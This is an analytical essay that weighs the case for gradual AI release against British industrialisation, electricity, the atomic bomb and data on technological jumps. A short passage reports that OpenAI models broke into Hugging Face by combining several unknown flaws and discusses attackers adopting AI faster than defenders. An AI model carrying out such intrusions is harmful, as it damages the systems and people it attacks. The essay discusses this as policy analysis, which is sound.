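The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has much more time to adapt than the pace of releases suggests. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They do not mean that its effects will be small.

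Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, summarises the three stages in their argument. A new language model is an invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use that tool widely is diffusion. Invention can be very fast while diffusion remains slow. In the 2026 Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI's effects will take decades because so many things have to go right before it is useful across the economy.

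On this view, Alexander's objection is much weaker, because society does not have to adapt to every model in seven weeks. Most organisations will take years to change how they work, and they can correct mistakes as they go. Secrecy would add little time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan advises policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

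The workplace figures and Altman's surprise at them fit this account well, but they don't prove it, because a technology can spread slowly for three years and quickly in the fourth. One disappointing model doesn't prove it either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had become more sympathetic to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood that view.

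The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could transform society slowly and still be different in kind from past technologies. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the claim about time. If AI does change society over decades, people will have decades to respond, even if past experience is a poor guide to what they should do.

Cyberattacks are harder to adapt to. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy it, check that it is legal and safe, connect it to old systems and retrain its staff. A criminal group faces few of these obstacles, and it can do serious harm even if nobody else adopts the technology. Its victims install defences as slowly as institutions adopt other technology. Slow adoption protects people from harms that come through adoption, such as job losses or bad automated decisions, but it leaves them exposed to attackers who adopt AI faster.

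Models have already done this kind of damage with hardly any adoption. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face combined at least three previously unknown flaws, and the more capable of them had no public users. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Moody's, the credit-rating company, found no publicly documented campaign by real attackers on a comparable scale. Moody's thinks high computing costs and restricted access to frontier models are holding attackers back, and that these barriers are probably temporary.

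Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that criminals face bottlenecks too, since they must choose targets and turn stolen access into money, and that they themselves recommend building resilience. But that takes time, and here defenders have only the months before attackers catch up. The slow diffusion they expect over decades doesn't help a company whose software has a flaw that someone can exploit this year.

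Slow adoption also gives little protection against harm from models inside AI companies. A developer that wants to use its own model for research doesn't have to wait for customers, regulators or an unfamiliar supplier. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff at large after a 24-hour review.

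## What happened to society during British industrialisation

The industrialisation of Britain between about 1760 and 1850 suggests that gradual, public technological change does not ensure that society adapts well. The new machines spread over decades and in public view, yet by most estimates ordinary workers gained little in the first fifty years. Some lost their livelihoods, and effective laws against the worst harms came forty years or more after people began to complain of them. The case is unusually well documented, though it may be a limited guide to AI.

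### How fast the machines spread

In 1769, James Watt patented his improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a machine for spinning cotton, but these inventions changed the economy slowly. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculated that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. At that rate, output per worker would take nearly 190 years to double.

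Steam contributed almost nothing to this growth at first. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and the engines at work in 1830 supplied only about 165,000 horsepower. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850, and a peak of 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent.

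The change was also much faster in some trades than in others. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers, and most other people worked in trades that machines had hardly touched. But in cotton weaving, the share of cloth made by machine rose from 1% in 1812 to 95% in 1845, which is less than one working life.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, who later wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, published a book in 1845 on the condition of the English working class. He accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) used Engels' name for the decades when British output grew and wages hardly did. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage, meaning what wages could buy, by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage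 by 123%.

| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital, which includes houses, roads and canals as well as machines. New techniques let each worker produce more, which had the same effect as a larger workforce. But workers needed mills to work in and towns to live in, and employers could not easily substitute labour for capital. Capital therefore became scarce relative to labour, and its owners could charge more for it. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth.

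High profits eventually ended the shortage. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so all investment came out of profits and rents. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landowners about 14%:

investment as a share of national income = 0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × rents' share

Investment works out at 7.6% of national income using the estimated income shares for 1800, and 9.3% using those for 1840, when profits made up a much larger share. By about the middle of the nineteenth century, Britain had accumulated enough capital to match its new techniques, and wages began to rise with output.

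On this account, the pause in wage growth ended without anyone having to intervene, but it would have been hard to avoid because profits paid for the investment. Allen tested this by running his model with different histories. Without improvements in technology, neither output per worker nor inequality grew. With those improvements but no population growth, wages rose almost in step with output, because the country did not have to house and equip so many new people. Population growth alone can't explain the pause, though, since the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

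Other historians blame bad luck, including poor harvests, the wars with France, and the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until 1846. Allen thinks these mattered less, because his model reproduces the timing of the pause without them. That is some evidence for his account, though a model that fits one country's history doesn't rule out other causes.

### Did industrialists take the workers' share?

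The estimated size of the pause depends on how historians measure wages and prices, and they have argued about both for decades. Crafts compares four estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840.

| Whose estimate | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, using Feinstein's wages and his own price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
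| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also corrects Allen's estimate of growth in output per worker from 46% to 39%. If Clark is right about wages, they grew faster than output per worker, so there was no lag to explain. Clark concludes that workers gained the most. Allen replies that Clark's wage series still shows a pause in wage growth, and that Clark's estimate of national income relies on rents for newly let property, which rise before other rents when prices are rising.

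Crafts accepts Allen's wage series but disputes who got the gains. Suppose a mill pays a constant wage while the price of its cloth halves. The mill is now giving up twice as much cloth for each week's work, but if bread costs the same as before, its workers can't buy any more of it. Something like this happened across Britain as manufactured exports became cheaper. To find labour's share of national income, one should therefore divide wages by the price of what the country produced:

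labour's share = (average wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

By this measure, labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 59.2% in 1840. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but the increase came from landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. A later study by Allen, which Crafts cites, found labour's share unchanged between 1798 and 1846.

Crafts's argument about shares therefore seems stronger. Workers gained little mainly because there was little to gain and the population was growing at more than 1% a year. He estimates that population growth this fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

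On the wage series that Crafts and Allen both use, British workers' average pay bought only 2% more in 1820 than in 1790. Someone who started work in 1790 could have spent most of a career without a real rise in pay. An average that hardly changes can also include people whose pay doubled and people who were ruined, and some workers experienced both.

### The handloom weavers

Mechanisation made Britain's weavers prosperous before it ruined them. Inventors mechanised spinning, which makes yarn, before weaving, which turns yarn into cloth. Women who had spun at home lost the work, and many labourers' families never replaced those earnings. But the spinning mills made so much cheap yarn that merchants needed far more people to weave it. These weavers worked at home on hand-operated looms. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2017) estimates that by the early nineteenth century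 one British man in ten was weaving cotton.

Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830, according to the figures Crafts quotes. A pound was worth 240 pence at the time.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | None in use | None |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | About 0% |
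| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Weavers had plenty of warning about the power loom. Edmund Cartwright began work on one in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it without making it profitable. William Horrocks had a commercially usable version by about 1803. Power looms did not weave most of Britain's cotton cloth until around 1832.

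Horrocks's loom was slower than a good handloom weaver, averaging 35 passes of the shuttle a minute against about 65. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and pay women to operate it for less than handloom weavers earned. A machine that prepared the yarn also let one woman and an assistant run two looms.

Allen thinks the weavers' high pay brought the power loom into use sooner. He calculates that a standard piece of handwoven cloth cost 300 pence in the good years, and that a power loom could match this price at 33 passes a minute. If weavers' pay had stayed in its old proportion to building labourers' pay, the piece would have cost 245 pence, and the power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to match it, a speed it did not reach until around 1820. Someone would have had to fund years of further development without selling any cloth.

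These calculations are counterfactual, but events in Ireland support them. In the 1840s, when power looms had almost replaced handlooms in the English cotton industry, linen makers in Ulster still used handlooms. The power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, but Irish labour was too cheap for the switch to be profitable. After famine and emigration raised wages in the 1850s, the factories began to install power looms.

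The number of handweavers kept growing until about 1820, though their pay had started to fall by then. In 1835 there were still 188,000. Handweaving was easy to learn and people could do it at home. The obvious alternative was work in a weaving mill, but the mills mostly hired women and young people, so most handweavers stayed and accepted lower pay. Building labourers had earned about the same as weavers in 1770, but by the middle of the nineteenth century they earned three or four times as much.

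Weavers asked for help early, but in 1808 the House of Commons rejected a bill to give them a minimum wage. A select committee looked into their distress in the 1830s, and a royal commission reported on it in 1841. They never got a minimum wage, and their trade disappeared before Parliament did anything substantial for them.

### Children and towns

Many of the first factory workers were children. Parish officials sent orphans and other poor children to cotton mills as apprentices, often far from home, and later mills hired children who lived nearby with their parents. In 1832, a parliamentary committee heard from Matthew Crabtree, who had started in a woollen mill at eight. His normal day lasted from six in the morning to eight at night, with an hour's break at noon, and from five to nine in busy periods. The committee's chairman, Michael Sadler, was campaigning for a ten-hour day and chose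 witnesses who supported his case. But in 1833, a royal commission that was friendlier to employers also concluded that children were working too long for their health.

Children had always worked on farms and in cottages. Factories made their work more regular and harder to escape, but also easier for outsiders to see. Doctors could visit a mill with hundreds of children in it, and Parliament could regulate it.

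As with wages, the national average for health hid the worst conditions. Reconstructions from parish registers suggest that life expectancy at birth in England rose to about 40 by the 1820s and then hardly changed for half a century. William Farr, who compiled the government's statistics on deaths, calculated from 1841 figures that a newborn could expect to live 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool.

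In the fast-growing towns, families crowded into cheap housing with few drains and dirty water. Cholera reached Britain in 1831 and killed tens of thousands of people. The civil servant Edwin Chadwick reported in 1842 that labourers and their families in Manchester died at an average age of 17, compared with 38 in rural Rutland. Average age at death is not the same as life expectancy, because a town full of young families will have many young deaths, but better figures from the statistician William Farr also show a very wide gap.

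The shortage of capital that Allen describes helps explain why the towns were so bad. Britain built them cheaply because it had so much else to build. But the shortage doesn't explain why a country with rising profits took until the 1870s to require drains and clean water.

### Luddites

Workers who could not vote or legally form unions sometimes broke machines. The best-known were the Luddites, who named themselves after an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Their attacks began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread the next year to the skilled men who finished woollen cloth in Yorkshire and to the cotton districts of Lancashire. The last big attack, on a lace factory in Loughborough, came in 1816.

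Some Luddites objected to how machinery was used rather than to the machinery itself. Nottinghamshire knitters had used knitting frames for generations, but they complained that some employers were using them to make shoddy stockings with untrained, badly paid workers. In Yorkshire, the new shearing frames threatened to replace the finishers altogether. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms, which then wove only about 1% of cotton cloth. The hardship of 1812 was therefore probably caused more by expensive bread and trade lost through war than by power looms, but the attackers were right that the looms would eventually replace hand weavers.

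The government treated the attacks as a rebellion. It sent about 12,000 troops to the affected areas, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking a knitting frame punishable by death. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men. In these years, Parliament mostly changed the law to suit the machines' owners, including by removing older protections. It repealed laws restricting machinery in the woollen trade in 1809, ended magistrates' power to set wages in 1813, and abolished compulsory apprenticeship in 1814.

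### The Swing riots

A larger wave of rural unrest followed in 1830. Rioters signed threatening letters with the name of another imaginary leader, "Captain Swing". They wanted higher wages and poor relief, and they hated threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Hand threshing had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand, and a water-powered one about ten times as much.

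Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how far threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added the machines listed in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with records of more than 3,000 disturbances. Across the 9,674 parishes in their data, the chance of a riot was 13.6% where no machine was recorded and 26.1% where one was.

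This doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots, because places with machines may have differed in other ways. Farmers who feared a riot may also have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect. So Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay. Heavy soil should therefore have affected riots mainly by keeping machines out. Places with heavier soil had not been noticeably more or less violent before 1830, which supports this assumption.

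The method compares two effects of the soil. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the estimated effect of a machine:

−0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

The estimate is 6.6 when they also allow for differences between regions. A simple comparison, without the soil, gives only about 0.4.

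The higher figure of 6.4 riots per machine can't be right. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which at that rate would have caused 0.40 riots, but the average was only 0.31. The records probably missed many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 11% of these had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records included only about one machine in nine everywhere, a rough correction would put the true effect at about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

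The machines seem to have caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, so that labourers could no longer keep animals there. These comparisons do not use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them only suggestive.

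In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put the riots down, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 men and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this, so the finding deserves less weight. If it is right, the rioters considerably delayed the machines' adoption, and their districts also lost some of the benefits of later inventions.

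### How long the remedies took

Britain typically took two generations to get from the first serious complaints to an effective law. The table's starting dates are judgement calls, but other reasonable dates would also give long delays.

| Problem | Early warning or grievance | First step | Stronger remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hours in mills | 1784, doctors near Manchester object to long hours and night work | 1802, limits for apprentices, with weak enforcement | 1833, government inspectors | 49 years |
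| Workers without a vote | 1819, troops attack a crowd demanding reform at Peterloo in Manchester | 1832, votes mainly for middle-class men | 1867, votes for many working men in towns | 48 years |
| Ban on unions | 1799, Parliament passes the ban | 1824, repeal | 1871, secure legal status | 72 years |
| Disease in towns | 1832, first cholera epidemic | 1848, local health boards, mostly optional | 1875, compulsory duties for local authorities | 43 years |
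| Little schooling | 1807, the House of Lords rejects a bill for parish schools | 1833, a small government grant | 1880, compulsory attendance | 73 years |

Even the stronger remedies were limited. The 1833 act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, but at first only four inspectors enforced it across the whole country. They could seldom check a child's age until civil registration of births started in 1837. Farm labourers in the counties got the vote only in 1884, and women got it on equal terms with men in 1928.

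Doctors described the harm to children in the mills almost fifty years before Parliament sent inspectors, and committees collected volumes of evidence, so ignorance explains little of the delay. Many opponents of regulation could vote, but the people who suffered most could not. Opponents also warned of economic ruin. In 1837, the economist Nassau Senior argued that a mill made its entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so cutting the day to ten hours would eliminate that profit. Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing.

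David Ricardo, the leading economist of the early nineteenth century, at first expected machines to benefit workers. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts that he changed his mind after seeing weavers' wages collapse. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) also draws on the historian E. P. Thompson, who stressed that machines changed the work itself, forcing people into unhealthy factories where employers watched them closely and gave them little freedom.

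*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* argues that machines raise wages only if they come with new tasks in which workers are productive, or if other industries hire enough people. Even then, wages are unlikely to rise if workers can't press for a share of the gains. On this view, the benefits don't spread just because time passes.

Britain did create new kinds of work. Crafts reports that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 (8.6% of all families) in 1798 to 649,000 (15.4%) in 1846. But the dates don't fit well with the idea that bargaining power started the rise in wages. Average wages began to grow in earnest in the 1830s and 1840s, a generation before most urban working men could vote or unions had secure legal status. Allen's model also reproduces the start of this growth without including institutions.

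The argument about institutions is much stronger for harms that wages don't measure. Growing capital could raise pay without new laws, but it would not have taken seven-year-olds out of mills or made town councils build sewers. Those changes required people to organise and win votes in Parliament. Institutions probably also did more to keep wages rising later in the century than to start the rise.

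### Britain's attempt at secrecy

The machines were public in Britain, but Parliament tried to keep them from foreigners. From 1718, it was a crime to recruit skilled workers to work abroad, and those who refused to come home could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. Later acts banned the export of textile tools and machines, and by the 1780s they covered most of the new cotton machinery. The controls on skilled workers lasted until 1824. The government then began to license some machine exports and ended the remaining ban in 1843.

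The most famous breach was by Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in Derbyshire with Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Arkwright, and had learned both to build the machines and to run a mill. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York without telling his family where he was going. He took no drawings and relied on his memory. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already owned some imitation spinning machines, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater and local craftsmen built machines that worked, and his mill at Pawtucket was spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

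Others also took British textile technology abroad. A German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, opened a copy of Arkwright's mill near Düsseldorf in 1784, using a smuggled model and British know-how. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills around 1811 and studied the power looms. He and a mechanic, Paul Moody, had built their own version in Massachusetts by 1814.

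Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771. Germany had a copy 13 years later, and the United States had a working one after 19. The power loom took about 11 years to go from Horrocks's commercial version to Lowell's. Britain's laws explain only part of these delays. Brown's useless machines show how hard it was to use the technology without someone who already knew it, regardless of the law. And if Allen is right about wages, many countries would have been slow to adopt the machines even if Britain had given them away, because their labour was too cheap to be worth replacing.

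Secrecy also gave no extra time to people in Britain who needed to adapt. The bans were meant to protect British manufacturers from foreign competition, but let them install machines at home as fast as they liked. When Parliament considered lifting the ban on exporting machinery, many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep it, while machine makers wanted to sell abroad. By 1843, Belgium, France and the United States were making their own textile machines.

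## How far past technological change can guide expectations about AI

People draw two opposite lessons from British industrialisation. The hopeful one is that the machines spread gradually, society adjusted without collapsing, and later generations became much richer. Trajtenberg (2017) writes in *AI as the next GPT* (general-purpose technology) that dismal prophecies about great technological advances rarely come true. The gloomy lesson is that even slow, public change hurt ordinary people for two generations. The Geneva Observer's *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI* argues that a few factory owners decided how to use the machines in David Ricardo's time, and that an even smaller group of technology leaders seems to be taking the same path now.

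Both lessons are open to dispute. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) calls the gloomy account contested at best. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that industrialisation is not a template for a technology that does major harm to workers' living standards. Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century. However, people lost their livelihoods even in societies that avoided collapse.

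Even if historians agreed about wages, they could not use this case to show that gradual change is safer than sudden change, because they would need an example of each to compare. Nobody perfected the steam engine, the spinning machine and the power loom in secret and then introduced them all at once. The closest example is perhaps a country such as Japan, which imported mature machinery within a few decades of 1868, but its government had already seen the machines' effects in other countries.

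A sudden industrial revolution might not have been worse for everyone. Spinning machines arrived decades before a usable power loom, so many people went into handweaving, a trade that later disappeared. If both had arrived together, home spinners would still have lost their work, but far fewer people would have become handweavers. This is speculation, and a sudden change might have done more damage in other ways. But AI could have a similar effect if one model creates a boom in a job that a later model takes over.

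### Electricity

Electricity also spread gradually and in public, but its history is more useful for understanding why the benefits of a technology arrive late. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly another twenty years to reach 50%.

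Early factories ran all their machines from one steam engine, through rotating shafts and belts. Owners often began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But many owners saw no reason to scrap old factories that still worked, and engineers and managers needed years to learn how to design the new ones.

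This supports OpenAI's claim that people learn from using a technology. Factory owners could hardly have worked out the best layout for electric machines before they had any. Safety rules also followed experience. After badly installed wiring caused fires, American insurers, engineers and architects agreed on a national electrical code in 1897. They could learn this way because a fault usually burned down only one building, so people could still correct the wiring in others.

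The delay is a weaker guide to AI. Crafts finds that steam, electricity and computing all raised productivity after a lag, but that the lag was substantial only for steam and electricity. Today's slow adoption suggests that a company may have to reorganise its work to use a new AI model, but it rarely has to build a new factory.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb was developed in secret, unlike the power loom and the electric motor. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) treats the bomb as a reference case for AI and other technologies that might transform the world. Five powers worked on a bomb during the Second World War, but only the United States, with British help, built one before the war ended.

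Physicists themselves began the secrecy around nuclear research. In early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, Leo Szilard urged his colleagues not to publish evidence that the splitting could spread in a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but accepted a majority vote against it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris defeated the agreement by refusing to join it and publishing its results in March and April. By the end of April, Germany had started a secret nuclear project.

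Szilard had more success keeping research on graphite secret. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows down the particles released by splitting atoms. Fermi found that graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish this. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. But Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed, so they might have missed Fermi's result too.

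#### What secrecy hid, and from whom

Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Soviet officials guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of leading physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. Spies then supplied about 10,000 typed pages, according to one Soviet estimate. The spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed another important secret, that a bomb was possible at all, and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme.

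After the United States built the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. American secrecy may have slowed some of them, but the dates don't show by how much. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, yet Britain tested its bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Evidently a country needed money and factories as well as the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

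Meanwhile, most members of Congress did not know they were paying for the Manhattan Project. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating military spending, stopped asking about the project at the War Department's request. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, later said that one purpose of the secrecy was to keep the project from people who might interfere, including Congress. Kokotajlo draws the same contrast between ignorant legislators and informed spies when he argues against secret AI projects.

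The secrecy may also have affected the decision to use the bomb. According to Szilard, the politician James Byrnes argued that the government had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason. Byrnes's argument may have had little influence on the decision, but a project that has avoided scrutiny for years can be under pressure to produce something impressive when scrutiny comes.

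Nuclear secrecy began as a voluntary agreement among a few physicists, and wartime controls later became permanent government policy. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, takes its title from a legal category that Congress created in 1946. The law treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it existed, no matter who had produced it.

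#### A few people deciding for everyone

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. A group led by Robert Oppenheimer did further calculations and became convinced that this was impossible. They were right, and Ord gives them credit for checking. But because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and the people who did them wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that the project could have kept its secrets and still asked one group to argue against proceeding and another to redo the analysis independently.

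Scientists who wanted a say in how the government used the bomb had little influence. In June 1945, a committee in Chicago led by James Franck proposed in a report that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The committee also warned that keeping the basic science secret would not prevent an arms race. A panel of four physicists considered ways to demonstrate the bomb and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. In July, Szilard and 69 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first telling Japan the terms and giving it a chance to surrender, but the petition never reached him. The public could not join the debate because it did not know the bomb existed.

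Openness would have had risks too. Germany gave up large-scale work on an atomic bomb in 1942. Some American scientists might have stopped work if they had known this, but Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its programme if it had known how far the Americans had got. That was a strong reason for a democracy at war with Hitler to keep its work secret.

Three days after it bombed Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, which described much of its atomic bomb project but left out key technical details. The first version mentioned by mistake that some by-products can stop a reactor from working. The government removed the sentence from the second version, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned that the problem was important. So selective disclosure is possible, but readers can learn from what is left out.

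The atomic bomb is a better test of disclosure than of gradual release, because nobody could have released weaker bombs to the public and learned from their use. Ord also notes that the bomb's makers were at war and wanted a weapon, whereas AI companies mostly want a product. His most useful conclusion for AI is that even with security like that at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years, by his estimate. A company that planned to build powerful systems first and make them safe just before they became dangerous might therefore have almost no lead to use for safety work.

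The Second World War ended without an agreement to control nuclear weapons. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) examines the attempts to reach one between 1944 and 1951, including the American proposal for international control that gives the paper its name. It finds that radical schemes can win broad support when people face a technology that threatens their existence, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. Even if a frightening demonstration of AI led to many promises, it therefore might not lead to a lasting agreement.

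### How often technology jumps

The argument for gradual release assumes that each model will resemble the last. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, tested how often past technologies broke with their previous trends. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, if a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the progress arrived 95 years early.

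| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of 10 years or more | 20 |
| Trends with at least one jump of 100 years or more | 15 |
| Jumps of 10 years or more | 88, of which 39 were 100 years or more |
| Separate events behind those jumps | 63 |
| Events that clearly caused a jump of 100 years or more | 10 |

The last row is much smaller because many of the trends were too short or irregular to predict confidently. Researchers also chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance each year of a clear jump of a century or more, or about 1% per decade. That average includes long early periods with poor data, and most jumps happened after 1800.

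Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest sudden jumps in technological progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But there was no clear jump in how much explosive power a given sum of money could buy. An index that averages many AI skills can hide a similar jump in one of them.

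Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but this didn't speed up travel between Europe and America until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger ships. The change would have looked sudden to someone who watched only Atlantic crossings, but they could have seen it coming by following aircraft speed and range. An AI's coding and planning skills could similarly combine to make an attack possible, and tests of the separate skills could give a better warning than the public's experience of earlier models.

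Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. That rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace says this needs more checking, but if the pattern is real, a company that has just been surprised by a new model should expect the next one to arrive sooner or differ more from the one before it.

The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. This is weak evidence about current models because the chess data ended in 2018, the image data covered only three annual competitions, and none of the systems measured could write code or use a computer by itself.

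### Does the comparison with AI work?

Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls it somewhat odd to look to history for the effects of a radical innovation, which by definition has never existed before. But AI shares some features with earlier technologies, and Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests using such features to choose a precedent. Nuclear controls may be a suitable model if AI poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and depends on equipment that governments can monitor. The rules for genetic engineering may fit better if AI is dangerous but easy to obtain. Comparing features in this way can also show where the historical case for gradual release applies to AI.

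| Feature | Power loom | Atomic bomb | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 30 years from a usable machine to most cotton weaving | Six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb | A new leading model about every seven weeks |
| Work it could replace | One trade | Almost none | Perhaps most work |
| Acts by itself | No | No | Increasingly |
| What a copy requires | Skilled mechanics and a mill | Rare materials and huge factories | The weights and enough computers |
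| Can its owner withdraw it? | Yes, one machine at a time | Yes, until someone uses it | Yes if hosted, no if the weights are public |
| Who can see it | Workers, visitors and neighbours | Almost nobody before its use | Everyone or almost nobody, as the developer chooses |

If remedies took forty years or more in industrial Britain, a few weeks between AI models will not give society time to adapt. This weakens the case for gradual release at the present pace, but it does not favour secrecy, because faster progress also increases a secret developer's lead. It would be better for companies to release models in small steps and leave more time between them.

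Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually and unevenly. But he argues that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, its closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. During the Industrial Revolution, British workers who lost one kind of work could, at least eventually, look for another that machines couldn't do. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, says AI could differ from earlier automation partly because it automates mental work and can spread worldwide. The economist Anton Korinek warns in *Knowable Magazine* that even people who keep their jobs could see their pay fall.

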